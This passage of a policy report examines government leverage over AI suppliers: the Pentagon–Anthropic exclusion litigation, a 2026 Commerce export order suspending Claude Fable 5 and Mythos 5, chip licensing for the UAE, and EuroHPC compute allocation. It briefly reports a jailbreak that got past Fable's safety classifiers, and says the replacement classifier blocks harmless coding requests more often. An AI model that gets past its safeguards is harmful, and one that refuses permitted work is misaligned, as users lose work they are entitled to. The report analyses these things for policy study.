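The two courts also described the same events differently. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use. Lin emphasised that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection, while the majority emphasised the uncertainty the episode caused. On free speech, Lin saw the Pentagon's action as punishment for criticism, whereas the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon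 considered essential. On due process, the majority was satisfied with prompt notice and a later chance to contest the exclusion.

Some of these differences come from what each court was reviewing. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, both announced on social media in the language of a political quarrel. The appeals court was reviewing the Pentagon's exclusion of a product from its own supply chain. A judge could reasonably find the ban retaliatory and still accept the exclusion. But the same official made both designations on the same day, so the motives seem unlikely to have been entirely different.

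On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Neither ruling concerns the export directive the government sent Anthropic in June 2026. The appeals court's decision also does not revive the contractor boycott, because the government had already stopped defending the boycott's legal basis.

### Elected authority and a supplier's right to refuse

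The government's best argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and Congress can forbid the use, but neither controls a company's list of exclusions. If each supplier wrote its own list, the military would have to plan operations around several sets of private rules. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

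Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two exclusions. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have to wait for a private company's permission. Although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, having to make that call at the wrong moment would be enough to affect an operation.

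Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier knows its product's limits and may decline to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. A company that thinks its model will misidentify targets has a good reason to say so before anyone relies on it. It may also explain its reasons publicly, because whether a government should use AI to watch its own citizens concerns everyone. Allowing "all lawful uses" also lets the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. Anthropic could not see what Claude was doing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

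Anthropic and the government agree that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. They disagree about whether refusing a contract term can also justify barring the supplier from other companies' contracts. Anthropic has the better case for agencies with no military role, such as the Social Security Administration or the benefits agency, because a disagreement about autonomous weapons has no bearing on their decision letters. The government's case is stronger for subcontractors that build Claude into military systems, because the Pentagon might then be subject to restrictions it never agreed to.

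Anthropic's usage policy gave it less power than either side implied. The policy could not stop a forbidden use on Pentagon systems, so Hegseth's claim of a "veto" was exaggerated. For the same reason, it gave Americans little protection from surveillance unless the Pentagon chose to follow it. Refusals trained into the model would have been harder for the Pentagon to ignore, and the appeals court treated such refusals as part of the risk.

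### What it took to replace Claude

How quickly agencies removed Anthropic's models is a rough measure of how much they depended on them. GSA immediately suspended the models on USAi, its gateway for civilian agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into its own systems and those of its contractors, gave itself 180 days, until about 1 September. Anthropic was allowed to keep serving the Pentagon during that time, even while the Pentagon was calling the company an unacceptable danger.

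A deadline shows how long officials thought the work would take. The share of systems moved by a given date would be better evidence, especially as the injunction interrupted the removal in March and the second designation remained in force. How quickly an agency switches a tool off can also be misleading. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and, on 2 March, told staff to identify the tasks that depended on it and find alternatives, which an agency would ideally do before losing the service.

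Contractors also bore some of the cost. One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. Trade associations told the California court that members might have to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts, without clear guidance on work already produced with Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

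Civilian users of USAi lost Claude because their own government withdrew it. The benefits agency could lose its assistant in the same way, even if its supplier had done nothing wrong and its officials were satisfied.

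## When the supplier's home government cuts off or conditions access

A foreign agency can also lose its assistant when the supplier's home government restricts access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That night the company switched both off for all customers worldwide, and access did not return until 1 July. The restriction was the first known use of US export controls against a specific AI model already in service.

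### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange) blocked requests that looked like cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak).

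The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company had refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

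Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It required the company to obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

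Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

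The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

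Lutnick named that second risk but did not explain how the models would reach such users. The rule concerns a short list of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including Canada and the Netherlands.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Asking for a passport would not have settled every case either, because the regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A French citizen with a US green card could still have used the models. When a customer's software calls a model, the developer may see only the customer's account, not the person behind the request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude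 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns companies to look for foreign staff who reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents.

Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Exemption and withdrawal

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to a Semafor report summarised in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". For four days, a cabinet secretary decided which organisations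 could use a commercial model.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Customers therefore got back a slightly different product, and the order had affected control over changes to the service as well as over whether it ran and who could use it.

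Anthropic says its tests undermined the reason for the order. It reports that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese-developed Kimi K2.7. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the comparison is specific enough for others to repeat. The comparison covers only the reported technique, and the government may have worried about what a better jailbreak would unlock. Axios could not establish exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

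### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

An export normally moves an item across a border, but US law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". If a French engineer in California reads the controlled design of a chip, the law treats the design as having been exported to France.

To apply this to Fable, Commerce first has to show that the model is controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify such an item. The firm knows of no earlier case in which the department treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

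Commerce then has to show that answering a prompt releases the model, which its past advice contradicts. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the bureau still had them on its website in June 2026. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, adds that the bureau decided in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. A caseworker who asks Fable for a summary receives a few paragraphs of text and never sees the weights.

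In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown takes the bill to mean that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that was in doubt.

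Commerce has two better arguments than its letter suggests. One is that enough access can transfer some of a model's capability without its weights, through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that object code can also be reverse-engineered, yet the law does not treat its release as a deemed export.

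Rozenshtein, a law professor, makes the other argument, that if a model writes working attack code, the answer may be information needed to develop or use controlled tools, and the user has plainly received it. This seems to me too narrow a basis for a general ban, because it would justify controlling those answers but not a summary of a claimant's medical file. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two kinds of answer. The deemed-export rule fits best where foreign employees handle the weights directly, although cutting them off could remove some of the people needed to fix the model.

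### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, arguing that the order exceeded the export control statute. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company also claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the model's answers are informational materials, which sanctions law protects. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). No judge therefore decided whether network access is an export, and Commerce could make the same argument again.

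Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Customers needed the answers too, because an agency that does not know what would end a suspension cannot decide whether to wait or move to another model.

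### The executive order of 2 June and what followed

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government preview "covered models" before other trusted partners see them. A classified threshold determines which models count, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Federal agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities.

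When its models returned, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Another developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process.

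The arrangement remains formally voluntary. But a developer that declines a preview now knows that Commerce once used a letter to take a competitor's model off the market within hours. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau instead publish a control in a temporary category of its export list and state the technical features that trigger it. Developers would then know the threshold before release.

For other governments, early access still depends on the company. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although similar US organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This may have been a one-off decision. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days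 earlier and received a preview of Mythos in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A foreign public body can also lose access through a supplier's own choice, as appears to have happened here without a US order.

### What public bodies lost

The best-documented loss was in the United States. Two unnamed people told Defense One (2026) that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5, though one said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian federal networks, was about to gain access to Mythos but did not yet use it.

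The evidence from abroad is thinner. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that UK hospitals and government researchers found their tools disabled without warning, but names none of them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, again without naming a public body. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an offer of access to Mythos but had not settled the terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. It could lose a prospect but not a working tool. I have therefore found no

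 documented case, with the agency named, of a foreign public service that stopped because of the order.

This is a poor guide to how much damage a similar order could do. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for most agencies to approve it or build a service on it. The exposed customers were probably those whose software automatically adopts the newest model, a risk Greenberg Traurig also notes. An agency that had pinned its software to Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing. If Commerce restricted a model that agencies had used for a year, many more services would stop.

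### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

A government that wants to avoid such orders may build its own data centres, but the chips usually need American approval too. The largest test of this approach is in the United Arab Emirates, where President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology group, would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. OpenAI and Oracle would operate one part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026.

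Press reports at the time described a preliminary understanding that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in US data centres at least as large as those at home and to align their national security rules with American ones, including safeguards against chips being diverted elsewhere. G42 had earlier agreed to phase out Chinese hardware after US officials raised concerns about its ties to China.

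The licences came more slowly and in smaller numbers. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the United Arab Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. In September the Trump administration had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 dates from 2020, so the number of newer chips was much smaller. Later in November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. That maximum, which is not a count of chips delivered, was about a third of the yearly share reported for G42 in May.

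Before these deals, the Biden administration had tried to set general limits through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most countries and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing it. Rules from 2022 and 2023 then governed chip exports. They require exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to China and a group of other countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Exports to the Netherlands and most other close US allies do not normally need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the Emirates to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about two years, unless a company gained special status. The Emirates now have the prospect of far more chips, but there is no longer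 a published limit that applies to every country in their position.

A licence gives the United States most influence before the chips arrive. Once installed, they run without its permission, though officials can refuse the next shipment or punish a breach of the conditions. Some proposals would build location checks into the chips to help officials verify where they are. The United States has more immediate control through the American companies that operate part of the campus, because US law applies to them directly. Microsoft said it used its chips in the Emirates to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. An order like the one of 12 June would have removed Fable from those servers while leaving the chips running.

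### The case for such powers, and the objections

Governments have a serious reason to want a fast way of stopping a model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone discovers that the public version gives access to those skills, writing a regulation would take months, but an "is informed" letter takes effect the same day. For a hosted model, the letter's effect also reaches every user at once. Chip licensing can stop a hostile army from acquiring computing power through a friendly country. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

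The June letter met few of those conditions. The government gave no public criteria and, according to Rozenshtein, reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This encouraged suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Its choice of whom to exclude is also hard to defend. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that the order did not cover American cybercriminals but shut out French and British defenders of critical infrastructure. A country's own citizens are easier to investigate and prosecute, which partly justifies treating foreigners differently, but does not justify treating an allied agency like a hostile one. Leaders at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" framework for allied access, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

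R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is only partly right for a hosted model. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, and the company cut off access worldwide within hours, but it could not separate the users covered by the controls from the rest.

The long-term objection to cut-offs is that they drive customers away. A European Commission spokesperson said the episode illustrated Europe's need for more technological sovereignty. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares it with US controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the software was freely available worldwide. Frontier models differ because developers keep them on their own servers and running them takes data-centre hardware, but the comparison fits better as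 open-weight models improve. The Emirates, by contrast, accepted American conditions in exchange for chips, so a cut-off does not push every country towards independence.

### Which safeguards would have kept a service running

If the Dutch benefits agency had been running its assistant on Fable 5, caseworkers would have discovered the problem on Monday morning, because the letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. on Friday, Dutch time. They would have been without the model for 12 working days. At 100,000 letters a year, or about 400 per working day, some 4,800 letters would have been late or written by hand.

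| Safeguard | Order against one hosted model, as in June | Order against everything the US supplier offers |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificate or local data centre | No | No |
| Customer-held keys or confidential computing | No | No |
| Older model from the same supplier | Yes, if already tested | No |
| Second supplier through a gateway | Yes, if already tested | Yes, if the order does not cover that supplier |
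| Closed weights held by a European operator | Probably, for the installed copy | Probably, without updates |
| Closed model in an air-gapped installation | Yes, for the installed copy | Until the licence or hardware fails |
| Open weights on the agency's own servers | Yes | Until the hardware fails |

Local data centres would not have helped, because Fable also went offline on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and Anthropic had to restore it there after the order ended. Encryption would have kept the claimants' files private but would not have kept the assistant running. An EU assurance level 2 certificate would have covered the cloud service's resistance to a foreign shutdown, but not the developer's ability to withdraw a model it still hosted itself.

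The entries for a European operator depend partly on law that no court has tested. Lutnick addressed his restrictions to Anthropic, and a copy already lawfully installed in the Netherlands would need no new export to keep running. But the restrictions also cover re-exports and transfers within a country, so the operator might not be able to pass the model to another agency. It would need legal advice before relying on the copy for long, especially if it does business in the United States.

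A contract claim would not have restored the model either, and it might have been defeated by a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. The agency could still negotiate for immediate notice, a refund and help with moving to another model.

For a small agency, the easiest protection was an older model that it had already tested. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, but checking 300 past cases takes one person about 50 hours, which would use up more than half of the 12 days if the work started only after the shutdown. If an order covered more models, the agency would need one from a developer outside American jurisdiction, or open weights it could run itself. A model could also be withdrawn without any government order. The University of Surrey describes a paper that warns of the fragile finances of some frontier developers,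 and a tested second model would help in that case too.

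## Who gets time on publicly funded compute

An agency that wants to run open weights or train its own model needs chips, but few agencies could keep a large cluster busy enough to justify buying one. Many governments therefore pay for computing power centrally and share it out. Some own the machines, while others subsidise time on private companies' servers. Either way, somebody decides who gets time, and the operator gains some of the powers a commercial provider has over its customers.

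### Europe's AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with the countries that host them. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC has set up 19 AI factories in 16 countries, an investment of €2.6 billion. Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies and researchers use it.

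Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counted 30,324 GPUs in operation and 27,104 more on the way. The EU contributes about €578 million of the €1.23 billion in capital budgets Wood lists. Some of the factories are still waiting for their new machines. EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, a register of official decisions, first lists the board's choice of supplier for one of them, LUMI-AI, in August 2026. In November the board approved a tender for another, and cancelled and relaunched one for an industrial supercomputer.

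EuroHPC allocates only part of the time on these machines, because the host countries keep a share. On the Czech machine Karolina, EuroHPC's calls cover 35 per cent of capacity, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*. Companies using the AI industrial track can receive up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share (EuroHPC JU, 2025), which would be about a tenth of the total on a machine divided like Karolina.

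### Applying for time

Suppose the Dutch benefits agency wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on its past decision letters. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, the industrial track is only for companies. Public authorities apply through a separate call for science and collaborative EU projects, alongside universities and research institutes. Applicants can also come from outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. The Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations says in *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* that this call is for projects funded through EU programmes, so the agency should first ask whether a project with only Dutch funding qualifies.

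| Access mode | Intended users | Allocation | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies, start-ups, newcomers from industry | Small, for 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with bigger AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU hours, for up to a year | Evaluation after each of two monthly cut-offs |
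| AI for science and collaborative projects | Researchers, public authorities, industry | Fixed, for 12 months | 1 month of peer review |
| Extreme Scale | Projects with exceptionally large needs | 12 months | 6 months of peer review |

The figures for the first two modes come from EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* gives the size of the Large Scale allocations, and Pelegrin (2026) gives the terms of the last two modes.

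A Fast Lane allocation of 50,000 GPU hours would keep about 23 chips running continuously for three months, which is plenty to fine-tune a mid-sized model. The 4,096 chips that the Swiss team used at the peak of training Apertus would use it up in about 12 hours.

Small requests involve no competition. EuroHPC checks that a Playground applicant is eligible and that the project is technically feasible, and processes applications in the order they arrive. Companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator programme skip the evaluation and get priority. A committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals for ordinary large research projects, and successful applicants may wait up to four months after the cut-off (EuroHPC JU).

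The benefits agency's route has elements of both systems. Reviewers assess the proposal, and EuroHPC allocates the available time on a first-come, first-served basis. The cut-offs are "bimonthly", and if that means every two months, an agency that just misses one could wait about three months for a decision, while a start-up gets its answer within a week. Allocating time by order of arrival is easy to administer and hard to manipulate, but it favours applicants who can submit quickly. A public body that needs legal clearance to use its own letters will usually be slower, however useful its project.

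EuroHPC charges nothing for time awarded through its calls. Users must acknowledge the support in publications, take part in dissemination events and submit a final report. EuroHPC JU (2021) also planned to reserve up to 20 per cent of capacity for paying commercial customers, who would not go through peer review but could run only civilian applications.

### What users may do with the machine

The operator of each supercomputer sets rules on its use. Discoverer, in Sofia, is a good example because its access policy takes much of its text from EuroHPC's (Discoverer, 2024). *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) prohibits weapons and military work, cryptocurrency mining, reselling access and any computation outside the approved proposal. An agency granted time for drafting letters could not use it to train a fraud detector without written approval.

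The operator, a consortium called PetaSC, monitors security events, network traffic and how much computing each project uses. It does not routinely inspect the contents of users' files, but it may if the law, an audit right or a substantiated security concern requires it. Other users can see each project's name and how much computing it uses. The agency remains responsible for complying with data protection law, so it should remove names and case numbers from the letters before uploading them.

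The policy has no clause on who owns a trained model. It requires non-commercial users to publish their results and use them for non-profit purposes, while paying customers may keep theirs confidential. It is unclear whether "results" include the weights. The agency could easily publish a report on its method, but weights trained on claimants' letters might not be safe to release. The agency should settle this in its project agreement, which takes precedence over the policy if they conflict. It has 30 days after the project ends to copy its data off the machine, and it should copy the weights in that time too.

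Sanctions start with a written warning. PetaSC can then cancel jobs, reduce the allocation, suspend accounts or revoke access, and a record of misuse can count against later applications. In an emergency it can act without notice. Users may ask for an explanation or appeal under the procedures of the relevant call or contract. Misuse includes leaving much of an allocation idle without justification. This rule discourages applicants from hoarding hours, though it could also tempt users to run pointless jobs towards the end of a project's term.

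*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses public compute using Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear membership, monitoring, graduated sanctions and a say for users in changing the rules. Discoverer has the first three, but PetaSC's management approves changes to the policy and notifies users of substantive ones. The benefits agency would have little more influence over these terms than over a commercial provider's.

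The agency could train its model on Discoverer but could not run its assistant there. Users can reach the computing nodes only through a job queue, support is guaranteed only during weekday office hours, and the allocation ends when the project does. Public supercomputers of this sort can therefore help an agency change a model, but the agency must host the service elsewhere.

### Paying for time on private machines

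India subsidises computing time from private providers. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion), which also pays for models and language tools. Syed and colleagues put its capacity at 34,381 GPUs across 14 cloud companies. In January 2025 the government said it would cover up to 40 per cent of the cost for eligible users. At the full subsidy, a start-up using 10,000 hours at $2 an hour would pay $12,000 and the state would pay $8,000.

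Charging for compute discourages people from requesting hours they do not need, but it also excludes groups that cannot pay the remaining 60 per cent, such as a small university department. If the government subsidises each hour used, the provider bears the cost of idle chips unless the government has guaranteed it a minimum income. The number of GPUs shows how much capacity is available, but hours used would be a better measure of the programme's value.

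Singh and Sengupta warn that India could pay for computing power and domestic models without gaining lasting control over how the models behave. They point to the lack of a coordinated approach to updating models, correcting bias and checking behaviour after release.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States combines public machines with contributions from companies. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft contributed computing time or cloud credits. The pilot mainly serves researchers and educators based in the United States. Such contributions let a government offer more capacity than it has bought, but part of the programme then depends on companies' willingness to keep contributing.

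The EU now plans to buy time from private companies too. A regulation that took effect in January 2026 extended EuroHPC's remit to AI gigafactories, far larger facilities that industry would build and run (Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025)). The preliminary plans of June 2026 called for seven winning consortia. Four would start with at least 25,000 chips each and three with at least 40,000 each, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The first phase would therefore have at least 220,000, about seven times the number of GPUs Wood counted, though the two figures measure chips differently.

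Public money would cover up to a third of the investment in computing equipment. For a smaller gigafactory, the EU would pay €100 million in the first phase and member states would match it. In return, EuroHPC would receive computing time at a price each consortium offers in its bid. At a hypothetical €2 per GPU hour, the €200 million would buy 100 million hours, or about 2,300 chips running continuously for five years, roughly 9 per cent of a 25,000-chip facility. The price also has to cover electricity, buildings and staff, so the public share of the hours could be much smaller than its share of the investment, and officials should publish both.

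Gigafactories could be more useful to the benefits agency than today's supercomputers because the plans include running models as well as training them. Public users could get ready-made endpoints for inference and tools for searching their own documents, which is most of what the assistant needs. The European Commission promised the public sector access "under specific access conditions". The first phase may take up to 18 months to build after a contract is signed, so the agency should not plan on this capacity before 2028.

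### Three levels of control over compute

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who study the geography of cloud computing, propose testing a country's control over compute by where the machines stand, who owns the provider, and which company makes the accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. Data residency rules address location, and rules such as SecNumCloud's address ownership. A domestic chipmaker could keep supplying parts if a foreign government restricted exports.

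The count of 33 countries with AI chips in their public cloud regions covers only where the chips are. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* cites a related census that groups countries by what their hardware can do. The "Compute North" has enough for AI development, the "Compute South" mainly has chips suited to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has neither. The South's hardware may be enough for a benefits agency, which mostly needs to run finished models.

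The table applies the three levels to the main cases.

| Programme | Location | Provider | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers | Participating European countries | Public bodies or consortia with public backing | American designs |
| EU gigafactories, as planned | EU member states | Coordinator under EU control; partners and large customers may be foreign | Open to foreign designs; European ones encouraged |
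| IndiaAI | National infrastructure | Private cloud companies | Mostly foreign designs |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | American operators, Emirati builder | American designs |

EuroHPC does well on the first two levels, but every GPU model on Wood's list comes from Nvidia or AMD, so replacements and expansion depend on American export policy. The result also depends on whether an agency's hours come from the consortium's part of a gigafactory or from a part rented by a foreign cloud company, which could keep operational control of what it rents. Neither the three-level test nor the EU's assurance levels cover who controls the model.

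### Evidence on how well allocation works

By December 2025, EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). A node is a single server, often with several GPUs. Projects may not use all the hours they are awarded, and the decision times in the table above are targets rather than measured times. The median wait, the share of applicants who got what they requested and the proportion of chips busy on an average day would show much more about actual access.

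The published total does not separate public services from research and companies. The clearest large public-sector use is Destination Earth, the European Commission's project to simulate the climate and extreme weather. Wood reports that the project used about 10.6 million node hours between 2023 and 2025. That is about 7 per cent of the total awarded, although EuroHPC may count it separately because its board grants the project time as a strategic initiative. Four start-ups shared 8 million GPU hours from an AI competition, as much as 160 Fast Lane projects of the maximum size. Neither example shows how much time an ordinary agency can get.

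A document from the Council of the EU quotes an evaluation study that found EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building its infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and the public sector access. But that finding concerns the whole programme and predates most of the AI factories. A 2026 call on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, still asked applicants to identify common indicators for measuring the factories' impact. Without common indicators, officials can't compare a factory that helps 50 start-ups once with one that helps five agencies build lasting services.

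Independent audits have so far revealed little about who gets time on publicly funded compute. The European Court of Auditors' *Indicative timetable of publication of reports from January 2026 to December 2026* (2026) listed no performance audit devoted to EuroHPC or the AI factories. It did include the annual check on the reliability of joint undertakings' accounts and a wider audit of the EU's previous research programme. In 2024 the auditors criticised the Commission for poor monitoring of EU-funded AI projects in general (Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*).

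### Whether public compute is worth its cost

The case for public compute is strongest for users who could not otherwise afford to experiment. A university can train a model that no company would fund, as the Swiss did with Apertus, and a start-up can test an idea before it has investors. The support staff at AI factories also help people learn to use large machines, and some of those people will later work in government. An agency that has trained and tested its own model can negotiate more firmly with a commercial supplier because it has an alternative, but only if it also has a place to run the model.

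The case for owning a supercomputer is much weaker if it often sits idle. Most of its cost is fixed, so halving its use nearly doubles the cost of each useful hour. Chips also age quickly. Wood's count includes Nvidia A100s, which date from 2020, and a government that owns such chips must keep using them or buy new ones. A government that rents can move to newer chips when its contract ends, but may pay more in total if its demand is steady. Owning therefore suits research programmes with a constant queue of work, while renting is usually better for an agency whose needs may change.

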